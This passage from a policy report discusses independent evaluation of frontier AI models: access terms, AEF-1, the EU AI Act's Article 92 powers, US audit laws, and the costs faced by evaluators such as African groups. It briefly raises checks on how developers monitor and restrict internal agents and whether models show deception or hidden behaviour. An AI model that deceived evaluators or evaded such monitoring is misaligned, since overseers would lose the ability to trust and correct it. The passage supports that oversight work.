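In the second investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

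In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, even if its competitors did not. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. The usefulness of these commitments will depend on their terms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend starting with three areas: how the developer monitors its internal agents, what restricts those agents, and whether its models show behaviour such as deception. Under their proposal, evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that remained unresolved would go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice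 matured, to a government.

They also propose that a developer should grant any further request for information unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. This would help with unexpected findings, because an evaluator cannot negotiate in advance for a log they do not know exists.

Working on site can make leaks less likely because sensitive material stays in the building. But evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their work, so Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest separating evaluators from other operations and limiting what they can take away. Few organisations will get on-site access, and someone who spends months in a company's offices may become less willing to criticise it. Outsiders with API access see less, but they can be more independent, and many of them can repeat the same test.

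### What can evaluators insist on?

Developers' own policies leave them much discretion over external evaluation. Anthropic's policy provides for it "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments that its members use "where appropriate".

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises them as sufficient technical access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Technical access means at least open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internals. What counts as sufficient depends on the property being evaluated, so AEF-1 does not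 define one smallest interface for every claim. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids paying them based on the results. OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol seems hard to reconcile with the condition that evaluators control how results are presented.

EU law gives the strongest right of access, but only to the European Commission and the experts it appoints. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check the developer's compliance with the Act if the developer has not supplied enough information. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request source code as well as API access, and can fine a developer that fails to provide what it requests.

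The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 addresses several of the obstacles described above. The Commission can ask for all the access that the developer's employees have and can set minimum speeds for the service. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, which would help keep test items secret. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may count against the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models, many of whom gained it under such contracts.

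Laws in the United States focus more on audits and reporting. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify.

The table shows which claims each kind of access supports and who asks for it. AL1 to AL3 are the levels that Charnock and colleagues propose.

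| Access item | Claim it helps to test | Who requires or recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended queries | The model has a particular ability | AEF-1 requires it; part of AL1 |
| Adjustable settings and high rate limits | The model rarely fails, even at its most capable settings | Brundage and colleagues recommend both; the European Commission can set minimum speeds for its own evaluations |
| Helpful-only version and raw reasoning | A low score reflects inability, not refusal | The Code requires reasoning and the least-restricted versions for monitoring after release; part of AL1 |
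| At least 20 business days | A clean result is not due to a rushed test | The Code, for most evaluations |
| Fine-tuning | Customers could not easily restore a suppressed ability | The AI Evaluator Forum recommends it if customers can fine-tune the model; part of AL2 |
| Activations and gradients | The model has no hidden behaviour that the tests can detect | Part of AL3; the European Commission can demand the weights |
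| Internal systems, logs and staff | The developer controls its own agents | Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend it; Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-like access |

A private evaluator cannot fine a developer that refuses access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do. This would work only if the auditor could publish the refusal.

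### Who can use an open interface?

Even a public API costs money to use, and the evaluator needs staff who can design and run the tests. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their first assurance level and $1 million or more at the second.

Adan and colleagues distinguish the power to decide what to test from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that testing requires. They examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Groups that designed their own tests but depended on others for these resources had partial independence at most. For example, a developer can withdraw the free credits that a group uses to run its tests.

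Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. There is no record of Kenya running any of the models, but Adan and colleagues relied on published documents, so Kenya may still have been able to. They contrast this with the EU AI Office, which ran tests that others had designed. The Office has some of the strongest legal rights of access in the world, but an evaluator also needs the expertise to decide how to use them.

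The same interface can also provide weaker evidence in some languages than in others. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for each unit of useful output. Because developers charge in dollars, a fall in the local currency raises the price further. If a test costs twice as much in Kiswahili as in English, a budget that pays for 200 runs in English pays for only 100 in Kiswahili. If none of those runs fail, the 100 Kiswahili runs rule out failure rates above about 3%, while the 200 English runs rule out rates above about 1.5%.

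Adan and colleagues conclude that evaluators need control over priorities, methods and publication, and that they need lasting resources. A group whose credits run out in March cannot check a model update released in April, however good its evaluation of the earlier version was.
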